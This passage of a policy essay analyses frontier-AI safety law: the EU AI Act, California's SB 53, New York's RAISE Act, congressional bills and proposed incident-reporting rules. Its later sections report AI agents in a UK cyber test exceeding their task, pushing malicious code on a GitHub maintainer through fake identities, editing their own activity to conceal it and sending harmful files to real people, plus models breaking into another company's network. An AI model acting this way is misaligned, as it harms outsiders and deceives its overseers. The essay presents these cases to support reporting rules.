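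An expiry date on a restriction rightly makes officials show why it should continue. Without one, the developer has to persuade them to lift it and may promise almost anything to get its product back. Officials could still renew the restriction repeatedly, as governments often do with emergency measures, so a second renewal could require a judge's approval. If the danger turned out to be lasting and common to many models, the government would have to propose a general rule.

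American export law already contains something like this division between quick and considered measures. The department relied partly on a provision for interim controls on emerging technology. The four House members asked whether it had also consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the law requires before the department identifies such a technology. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. The dispute shows that a procedural limit needs precise wording, or officials will avoid it.

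The government can make some of its reasons public. The senators asked the administration for an unclassified reply with a classified annex if necessary, and an emergency order could take the same form. In the public part, the government might say that a model helps users attack industrial control systems and that the developer has not fixed the problem. The annex would contain the working method and the source. Outside experts with security clearance could check the technical claims, so judges would not have to choose between the government's engineers and the company's.

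The law will need to provide explicitly for court review. Moloney (2025) studied the same export control bureau's list of foreign companies and found little transparency, long delays and limited judicial review. The law should also let customers sue, because a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next model has good reason to avoid a lawsuit, even one it would win. In June, the legal technology firm Legion LegalTech went to court over the directive (The Next Web, 2026), while Anthropic complied and negotiated.

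These limits would place little burden on officials in the first hours of an emergency, when they would only have to identify the danger and point to some evidence. The other requirements would apply later. A judge might still lift an order too early, because the evidence of a new danger is often weak at first. The law could reduce that risk by setting a lower standard for the first 14 days, when judges would ask only whether the evidence could reasonably support the order. After that, they would have to demand more.

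Strict limits on formal orders could lead officials to rely on private requests. The restriction on GPT-5.6 was never an order, so none of the limits in the table would have applied to it. The senators asked how the administration records its informal requests to change a model, especially when a company faces export controls if it refuses. A law could require officials to put every request to delay or restrict a model in writing, with an end date, and to report it to Congress. It could also forbid them to treat a refusal as a reason for an emergency order. Under such a law, OpenAI could still have agreed to a limited launch, but it would have known it was free to decline.

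## What do binding AI safety laws require so far?

The binding laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to assess dangers, record how they will handle them and report serious incidents. They seldom set how safe a model must be. The EU AI Act has imposed such duties on developers of the most capable models since August 2025, and California has since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under both state laws, a large developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalize it for not following that framework. Congress is considering several stronger bills but has passed none.

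### The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act applies to any company (a "provider") that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, inform businesses that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

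Systemic risk is the Act's term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, for example to public health or safety. Article 51 presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria listed in an annex to the Act, such as the model's abilities and number of users. The threshold is a general rule in Eucken's sense. The power to designate gives officials more discretion, but developers can see in advance what officials will consider.

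Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that its model will cross it. The provider can argue that the model is not dangerous despite the computation, and the Commission decides. Article 55 then adds four safety duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
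- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

The article sets no level of danger at which a provider must withhold its model. It also requires "adequate" cybersecurity without defining the term. The EU left such details to a Code of Practice.

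### The Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, and about a thousand developers, researchers and civil-society groups took part. The experts published three drafts before the final version in July 2025. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that separate workshops gave the largest developers better access to the drafters. The drafters needed the developers' technical knowledge, but the complaint is much like Wörsdörfer's objection to industry influence in the European standards bodies.

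The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must write a safety framework covering four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. The company decides how much of each risk it will accept and must justify its choice. Before releasing a model, it sends the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards.

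The Code also sets specific deadlines where the Act's time limits are loosest. A developer that learns a training run will cross the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and have its framework in place within four weeks of notifying. After discovering an incident, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report the theft of a model's weights, and ten days to report a death.

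Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds Meta as much as Google. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission has said it will mainly check whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more questions. The Commission can also consider a company's commitments under the Code when setting a fine. Signing does not give a company immunity or the formal presumption of compliance that following an official European technical standard will provide.

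### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied without fines for their first year. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, a short time for an investigation of this kind, so it is not yet clear whether the AI Office can enforce the duties against a large developer.

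In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that left the Act's safety duties in Article 55 and the August 2026 start of enforcement unchanged. The Commission wanted to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, because the technical standards for them were late. It also wanted the AI Office to supervise applications that a provider builds on its own model.

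### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have the most duties.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable danger that one incident involving a model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must also describe how the developer secures its model weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The developer must follow the framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification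 within 30 days.

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report when it releases a new model and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. Its civil penalty applies only to large developers.

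The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade large developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments, made in March 2026, dropped the ban, cut the penalties and brought most of the text into line with California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

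| Law | Covered company | Trigger | Duty | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provider of a general-purpose model | Training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, or is certain to | Notify the Commission | Two weeks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Serious incident | Report to the AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Same |
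| SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | In force since January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Any frontier developer | Critical safety incident | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
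| RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | A model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Write, publish and follow a safety framework | From January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| RAISE Act | Frontier developer with revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incident | Report to the new state office | 72 hours | Same |

Illinois has since joined them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws together because all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect how California implements its law to influence AI governance well beyond the state.

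### What it means to bind a company to its own framework

The state laws make a company's voluntary commitments legally binding without deciding what it should promise. For example, one developer might promise in its framework to delay any model that gives a layperson substantial help toward a biological weapon in two independent tests, while a rival promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" for severe risks. If both then released models that gave such help in both tests, the first developer would have broken the law, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the second had.

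A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks were already vague when they had no legal force, and a penalty for breaking precise promises gives companies another reason not to make them. Customers, employees and investors may press companies for fuller, more precise promises if they read and compare the frameworks.

The laws make changes to companies' frameworks more visible. Zhu found that companies often revised these frameworks without telling readers what had changed. In California, a large developer would now break the law if it weakened an important promise without publishing a justification. It could still weaken the promise if it gave its reasons, and the statute sets no standard for which reasons are good enough.

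One condition in the test for general rules is that the law should leave the method to the firm. California and New York also let the firm set much of the aim, since it chooses the level of danger at which it will act. New York's abandoned ban would have set that aim in law, but "unreasonable risk" is so open-ended that developers would have learned its meaning mainly from lawsuits. The European approach lies between the state laws and the abandoned ban. A provider that signs the Code also chooses how much risk to accept, but it must cover four named dangers, and Article 55 requires it to reduce systemic risks regardless of its framework.

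The penalties differ even more. In the earlier example of two competing developers, each gained $20 million by cutting its tests. California's maximum penalty would remove that gain only if a court found more than twenty separate violations. A developer with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could face a European fine of up to €600 million, which would outweigh the gain even if officials caught only one violation in four. But the Commission may fine a company much less than the maximum, and a public lawsuit by California's attorney general could cost a developer more in lost business than the penalty.

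### South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. Since 2023, China has required public AI services that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. These binding rules apply before release but are aimed largely at forbidden content. The United Kingdom still relies on voluntary cooperation with its AI Security Institute, although its government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models.

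### The bills before Congress

In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the year's first detailed bipartisan proposal, a 269-page discussion draft titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The draft also provided for audits twice a year by licensed private organizations. IAPP's *A view from DC* observes that it would have applied the states' model nationally with much higher penalties, up to $1 million per violation per day.

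Obernolte and Trahan then made the frontier safety part a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow (Targeted News Service). The details below come from the July version.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) divides developers above 10²⁶ FLOP into three tiers by money:

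| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Write, publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed organization for continuing assessment |

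The FRONTIER Act closes a gap in the state laws by counting expenditure. A laboratory that had spent $2 billion on AI but earned only $100 million over three years would count as large under the Act but not under California's law. The bill lets the official in charge raise the thresholds as technology advances but not lower them, even if developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation.

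Much of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, follows California's law. It requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, the same words that California uses. But it defines a critical safety incident more broadly. California counts stolen model weights or a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured, a condition the federal bill doesn't include. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into another company's network, but nobody was physically hurt. The bill would still have made a loss of control like this reportable.

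The bill would also give a new under secretary of commerce 180 days to issue minimum requirements for the content of all frameworks, after public notice and comment. The yearly audit would check whether a large developer followed its framework. For very large developers, a licensed organization would also judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, though the developer could pay for the audit.

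"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is hard to apply because nobody can yet measure the probability of a catastrophe precisely enough. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $100 billion but might cause a catastrophe that would do $5 trillion of damage. An assessor who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent expects a loss of $50 billion and approves the safeguards. A colleague who puts it at 3 percent expects a loss of $150 billion and rejects them.

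The bill includes most of the limits on emergency powers that seem necessary after the events of June 2026. The secretary of commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Congress would receive every order.

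The bill makes this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on such grounds. The Commerce Department could no longer use an export-control letter to deal with an imminent catastrophe, though it might still cite another reason, such as use by a foreign army. The provisional period is also long enough that one order could have covered all 18 days of the controls on Anthropic's models.

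In September, majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), the draft would also let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps.

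A company cannot satisfy a duty of care by keeping a weak promise, as it can with a duty to follow a framework. But developers would know less in advance about what a duty of care required. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests or how much power the government should hold. By mid-September they had published no text, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected a "rocky road ahead".

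The newest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published as an outline on November 19. It would require frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that companies currently "write their own rules". Whether the bill would change that depends on who decides what the frameworks contain. The sponsors still have to specify this in the legislative text.

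Other groups want Congress to settle this point now. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organizations asked that the government, not AI companies, set the binding standards. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

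Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked the same month. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might make dangerous models legally harder to stop than they are today. A company that asks for regulation may sincerely want it but still prefer a version that suits its business, so its support for a law is weak evidence that the law is strict enough.

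### Should federal law override state law?

The sponsors agree more about the safety duties than about what should happen to the states' laws. Congress can preempt state law by passing a federal statute that replaces it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so supporters of preemption still need Congress to pass a law.

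The proposals treat the states as follows:

- The June draft would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate AI development, but only for three years.
- The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. It is narrower, but the July summary mentions no expiry date. State attorneys general could opt in to help enforce the federal law.
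- The Senate draft would also override state AI laws.
- The SAFE AI Act would set a minimum and let states require more.

*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that a uniform standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations. Eucken would have recognized the concern, since Böhm complained about a similar patchwork of private trade terms in Germany. If each of the fifty states had its own safety law, a small developer might spend more on lawyers than on testing, while a large one could easily afford both.

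State laws differ only mildly for now. California and New York use the same computation and revenue thresholds and impose nearly the same framework duty. California gives a developer 15 days to report an incident and New York gives 72 hours, so a company that reports everything within 72 hours will usually satisfy both. The case for a single law would be stronger if a state adopted something quite different, such as its own licensing system or list of forbidden abilities.

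Opponents fear that Congress will replace working laws with weaker ones and then leave those unchanged for years. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that the June draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". Some conservatives object too. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. History supports part of the opponents' argument, since California and New York legislated while Congress was still debating, and the federal bills borrow heavily from their laws.

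But a federal law that overrides state law need not be weak. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would protect Californians more than SB 53 does, because it adds audits, an outside assessment of safeguards and a power to stop dangerous models. A state loses little if Congress overrides only the duties that the federal law covers better, unless the federal agency later fails to enforce them, because the state could not then restore its own rules. An expiry date on the override, like the three years in the June draft, would make Congress reconsider it after seeing how the agency performed.

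Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cruz and Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda, and Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee. The news site Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely.

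The result makes a broad override of state AI laws without strong federal duties less likely, but it does not settle the dispute. Trahan, a Democrat, supports an override, while Maloy, a Republican, wants room for Utah's own safeguards. Any bill also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and his administration has tried to limit state AI laws. Democrats may have to accept some preemption to get federal duties that Trump would otherwise veto.

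### Do binding rules help foreign rivals?

The most common objection to these laws is that they slow down the companies that obey them while competitors elsewhere continue. American critics usually worry about China, and European critics also worry about the United States. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. The Commission kept to its timetable for general-purpose models, though it later proposed the delay for high-risk systems.

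A law can bind foreigners who want to sell in the market it governs. The EU Act applies to a Chinese or American provider as it does to a French one. Wörsdörfer counts this reach among the Act's strengths and mentions a possible "Brussels Effect", in which companies follow European rules worldwide because running two versions of a product is inconvenient. The FRONTIER Act likewise covers companies that operate in foreign commerce.

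This answer works less well for open models. If a developer in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights, an engineer in Ohio can download them even if the developer has no American office. Officials could act against an American cloud company that hosts the model, but they would struggle to collect a fine in China and could not delete private copies. A foreign model may also be trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would put it outside the American laws.

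The size of the burden matters too. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. If frameworks, audits and reports cost it $50 million a year, they would add 1.5 percent to that spending. The burden could be much heavier for a small company, which is one reason the laws reserve most duties for large ones. Delay may matter more than expense to developers competing to release models, but California lets them publish their reports on the day of release, and Article 55 requires no official approval beforehand. A company that already tests its models carefully should lose little time complying with either law.

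Some duties would even help a country against its rivals. A foreign laboratory that steals a model's weights gets the results of years of research while spending almost nothing. Most signatories of the 2023 White House commitments published little evidence that they secure their weights. A binding duty to protect weights could therefore preserve the lead that, according to the objection, regulation would lose.

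The objection is strongest against a power to stop a model. If officials suspended an American system for 90 days and a Chinese laboratory released an equally dangerous one in the meantime, the world would be little safer and the American developer would have lost three months. The suspension could still be right if the danger came from a flaw in that model, or if the pause gave hospitals and power companies time to repair their software. Officials therefore need to consider what a rival is likely to release and when, though they will often have to guess.

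A common international rule would answer the objection more completely. Wörsdörfer recommends unified standards, ideally global ones, so that companies cannot move to whichever country has the weakest rules. The United States and China have no such agreement on frontier models, and verifying one would be difficult. Until they have one, laws that require records, reports and secure model weights are much easier to defend against this objection than proposals that would let a government hold a model back.

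## Which safety duties can be written as general rules now?

Lawmakers can already write four safety duties as general rules: publishing a safety framework and test results, reporting serious incidents, protecting employees who report dangers, and giving outside assessors access. None of these requires a legislature to decide how safe a model must be. They do well on the five-part test, although outsiders will find it hard to tell whether what a company publishes is true or whether it has reported every incident.

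| Duty | Can lawmakers state it in advance? | Can outsiders check it? | Does it fall equally on firms in the same position? | Will it last? | Does it leave the method to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish framework and results | Yes | They can see the document, but not whether it is true | Yes, above a threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Report incidents | Yes, with precise definitions | Partly, if firms keep records | Yes, if it also covers outside testers | Mostly, though new kinds of incident will appear | Yes |
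| Protect employees | Yes | Yes, courts can read the contracts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Admit assessors | Yes | Yes, if assessors may disclose what the firm refused | Only if firms cannot pick lenient assessors | Yes, if the law does not fix the tests | Yes |

The duties also support one another, because a regulator will rarely discover a false statement or a hidden incident unless an employee or an assessor with access to the company's records reveals it.

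### Publishing frameworks and test results

Customers and insurers can compare a company's conduct with its framework only if the company publishes both the framework and its test results. A ban on false statements gives them a reason to believe what they read. California's law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

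The law should specify which questions companies must answer, but not what the answers must be. For each new model, a developer could report which dangers it tested for, which methods it used, whether the safeguards were on during testing, who ran the tests and what they found. A company that had not tested for biological risks would have to say so. Developers that revised their frameworks would list every material change and its direction, as Zhu proposed.

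The ban needs to cover misleading statements as well as false ones. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Faster research brings more capable models sooner. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this sentence about the speedup with the private version of the report, which Anthropic had shown to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

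Anthropic's public sentence may well have been true, so a ban on false statements alone would not have helped. US securities law also forbids half-truths, which mislead by leaving out an important fact. In 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that investors can sue over half-truths under the main antifraud rule, but not over pure silence. A safety law could likewise ban half-truths and use its fixed questions to address silence. A court might still excuse Anthropic, because the company's private doubts pointed in both directions. A simpler rule would require a company that publishes a conclusion based on an internal estimate to publish the estimate and its uncertainty too, or to indicate that it has removed them.

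Investigators also need the private version to compare with the public one. California requires companies to keep for five years any information they redact. Outside reviewers can help before an investigation becomes necessary. METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research and expected the company to revise the public text in response. METR promised a further review if other changes affected its opinion.

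The main objection is that publication helps attackers and competitors. If a company explained exactly how its testers got past the safeguards on weapons questions, readers could do the same. California therefore lets companies redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided they describe what kind of information they removed and why.

American companies may also argue that such duties violate their freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A duty to publish test results would probably be harder to challenge than a duty to give opinions on disputed risks, because test results are factual.

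### Why aviation reports near misses

In the fall of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines did not hear of it. Six weeks later a TWA jet made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States then set up a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and mechanics could report near misses. NASA has run it since 1976 because aviation workers did not trust the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports and issues warnings. If a pilot files a report within ten days of an unintentional violation, the FAA normally waives the penalty, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. The system receives about 100,000 reports a year.

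Outside this voluntary system, reporting is mandatory for accidents and certain serious incidents. American aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately if, for example, an aircraft catches fire in flight or its flight controls fail. Because these incidents are listed in advance, operators do not have to judge in a hurry what counts as serious.

AI developers similarly need to learn from one another. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, OpenAI made a security disclosure on July 21, 2026, and three incidents in Anthropic's cyber tests were disclosed on July 30. Between those dates, models attacked outsiders during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models.

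### A model clause

The following clause is an original draft for a law on frontier models. The deadlines and the sum of money are illustrations.

> 1. An **operator** is the developer of a frontier model, or any other organization that runs the model without the safeguards the developer applies for the general public.
> 2. An **incident** is an event in which (a) a frontier model substantially contributes to a death, a serious injury or damage above $1 million; (b) a frontier model breaks into an outside computer system that nobody instructed it to enter; or (c) somebody steals a frontier model's weights.
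> 3. A **near miss** is an event in which a frontier model takes a harmful action against an outside person or system without instructions to do so, and which would probably have become an incident if a person, a safeguard or luck had not prevented it.
> 4. An operator must report an incident to the authority within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred, and a near miss within 15 days. Connected events need only one report.
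> 5. An operator that is not the developer must send the developer a copy at the same time.
> 6. The authority may not fine an operator for an honest mistake that the operator discloses in a near-miss report filed on time.

The reporting clause would cover companies that receive Anthropic's Mythos 5, but ordinary customers would not have to report anything. According to iTnews, Mythos 5 is available by invitation only and lacks the safety filters of its public counterpart.

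### How the clause would apply to the UK test

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents, models that work through a task by themselves, had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI tested seven models over 122 attempts. To measure the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute stopped every run within an hour. It then found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, starting on July 25. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

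The most serious case involved an open-source project on GitHub. A Mythos 5 agent proposed a change that contained malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. One of them suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

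Under the clause, this was a near miss because the agent took a harmful action against outsiders without being instructed to, and the code could have reached other people's computers if the maintainer had approved it. If the recipient had opened the file on an ordinary computer and the code had broken in, the event would have been an incident, with a 72-hour deadline.

The duty would apply even though the agents never escaped their test environment, because AISI had given them internet access and they could reach outsiders without escaping. It would also apply to the runs that AISI had set up wrongly, in which the task appeared to the agent to be unsolvable within the permitted limits. AISI would include the setup error in its report because it helps to explain the behavior, but outsiders were in the same danger whatever the cause. The duty would not depend on whether the agent treated the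 scenario as fictional, which AISI could not determine with certainty.

AISI would have to report because it was running the model without the usual safeguards. It recognized the malicious code on July 28, so its deadline would be August 12. It would file one report rather than 19 because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent. Anthropic would receive a copy and could look for similar behavior elsewhere. AISI would also have to assess the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and send OpenAI a copy if those actions met the definition.

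California's law would probably not have required a report, because nobody died or was injured and the law puts the duty on developers. An American statute also could not easily bind AISI, a British government body. But it could require developers to include the reporting duty in their contracts with every tester that receives a model without its safeguards. AISI did disclose the events, notify GitHub and contact others affected. The contracts would also require such disclosure from less conscientious testers.

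### Too many reports, and too few

Most unwanted actions by agents, such as deleting the wrong file on the user's own computer, would not meet the definition, because they do not affect outsiders and could not have become an incident. This limits how many trivial reports the authority would receive, which companies may raise as an objection to the clause. If a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and do something unwanted in one of every 100,000, the developer would have to report only a minority of the 100 resulting events.

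The definition matters because people use "near miss" loosely. METR (2026) applied the term to two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and in May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data. METR was right to publish both, but neither would fall under the clause, because the attackers were people and did not obtain a model's weights.

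Companies may also fail to report events that embarrass them. Clause 6 reduces their fear of punishment, as the FAA's waiver does for pilots. California partly separates learning from punishment, as aviation does, since developers report to the Office of Emergency Services while the attorney general brings lawsuits. AI has an advantage over aviation because an agent's actions leave a detailed record. AISI found the 19 actions by scanning transcripts automatically and having experts read them. If the law required operators to keep such transcripts for a year, an inspector could check a sample for events that nobody reported.

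### Protecting employees who report dangers

Employees often know about a danger before anyone outside the company. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees revealed 17 percent of the large frauds they studied at American companies, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI safety is a different field, but its regulators also depend on what insiders know.

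General whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken a law. But an AI engineer may find a danger that no law forbids, such as a monitoring system that misses half of what a model does. California therefore also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, but only if their job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who happened to see a disabled safeguard might not qualify.

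A better rule would cover everyone who learns of the danger through work for the developer, including former employees, contractors and the staff of outside assessors. The EU's Whistleblower Directive is about this broad, and since August 2026 it has applied to violations of the AI Act. A person who reports the danger should need only a reasonable belief that it exists, because few employees can prove it alone.

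The law also has to say whom employees may tell. An internal channel is the fastest way to fix many problems, and California requires large developers to have an anonymous one. Employees should be equally free to go straight to the authority, to a legislator who oversees it, or to an assessor working inside the company. Going to the press is riskier because a dangerous method cannot be made secret again once it is published. The EU directive protects public disclosure mainly when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent, and a safety law could do the same.

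Secrecy agreements can make these rights useless. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his shares made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After press reports, OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them.

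A statute could void any contract term that stops a person from reporting a danger to a protected recipient or takes away their pay or shares for reporting it. Employers could still forbid staff to give model weights to a rival. An SEC rule already bans agreements that keep people from reporting securities violations to the commission, and the SEC has fined companies for such wording even when they had not enforced it. Inspectors can check this duty more easily than almost any other because they only need to read the contracts.

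Employees will sometimes raise false alarms or use a safety complaint in a private dispute, which is the main objection to protecting them. But a mistaken report takes the company only a few meetings to resolve if the authority keeps it confidential, and the law need not protect anyone who knowingly lies. Companies have better reason to worry about leaks, so the authority has to store the reports securely.

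### The access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave assessors

Until recently, outside testers often examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this misses important dangers. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger may lie in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that does not cover every use. Apollo adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo benefits from wider access because it does this kind of assessment itself, but the incident supports its argument.

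In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic started first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors.

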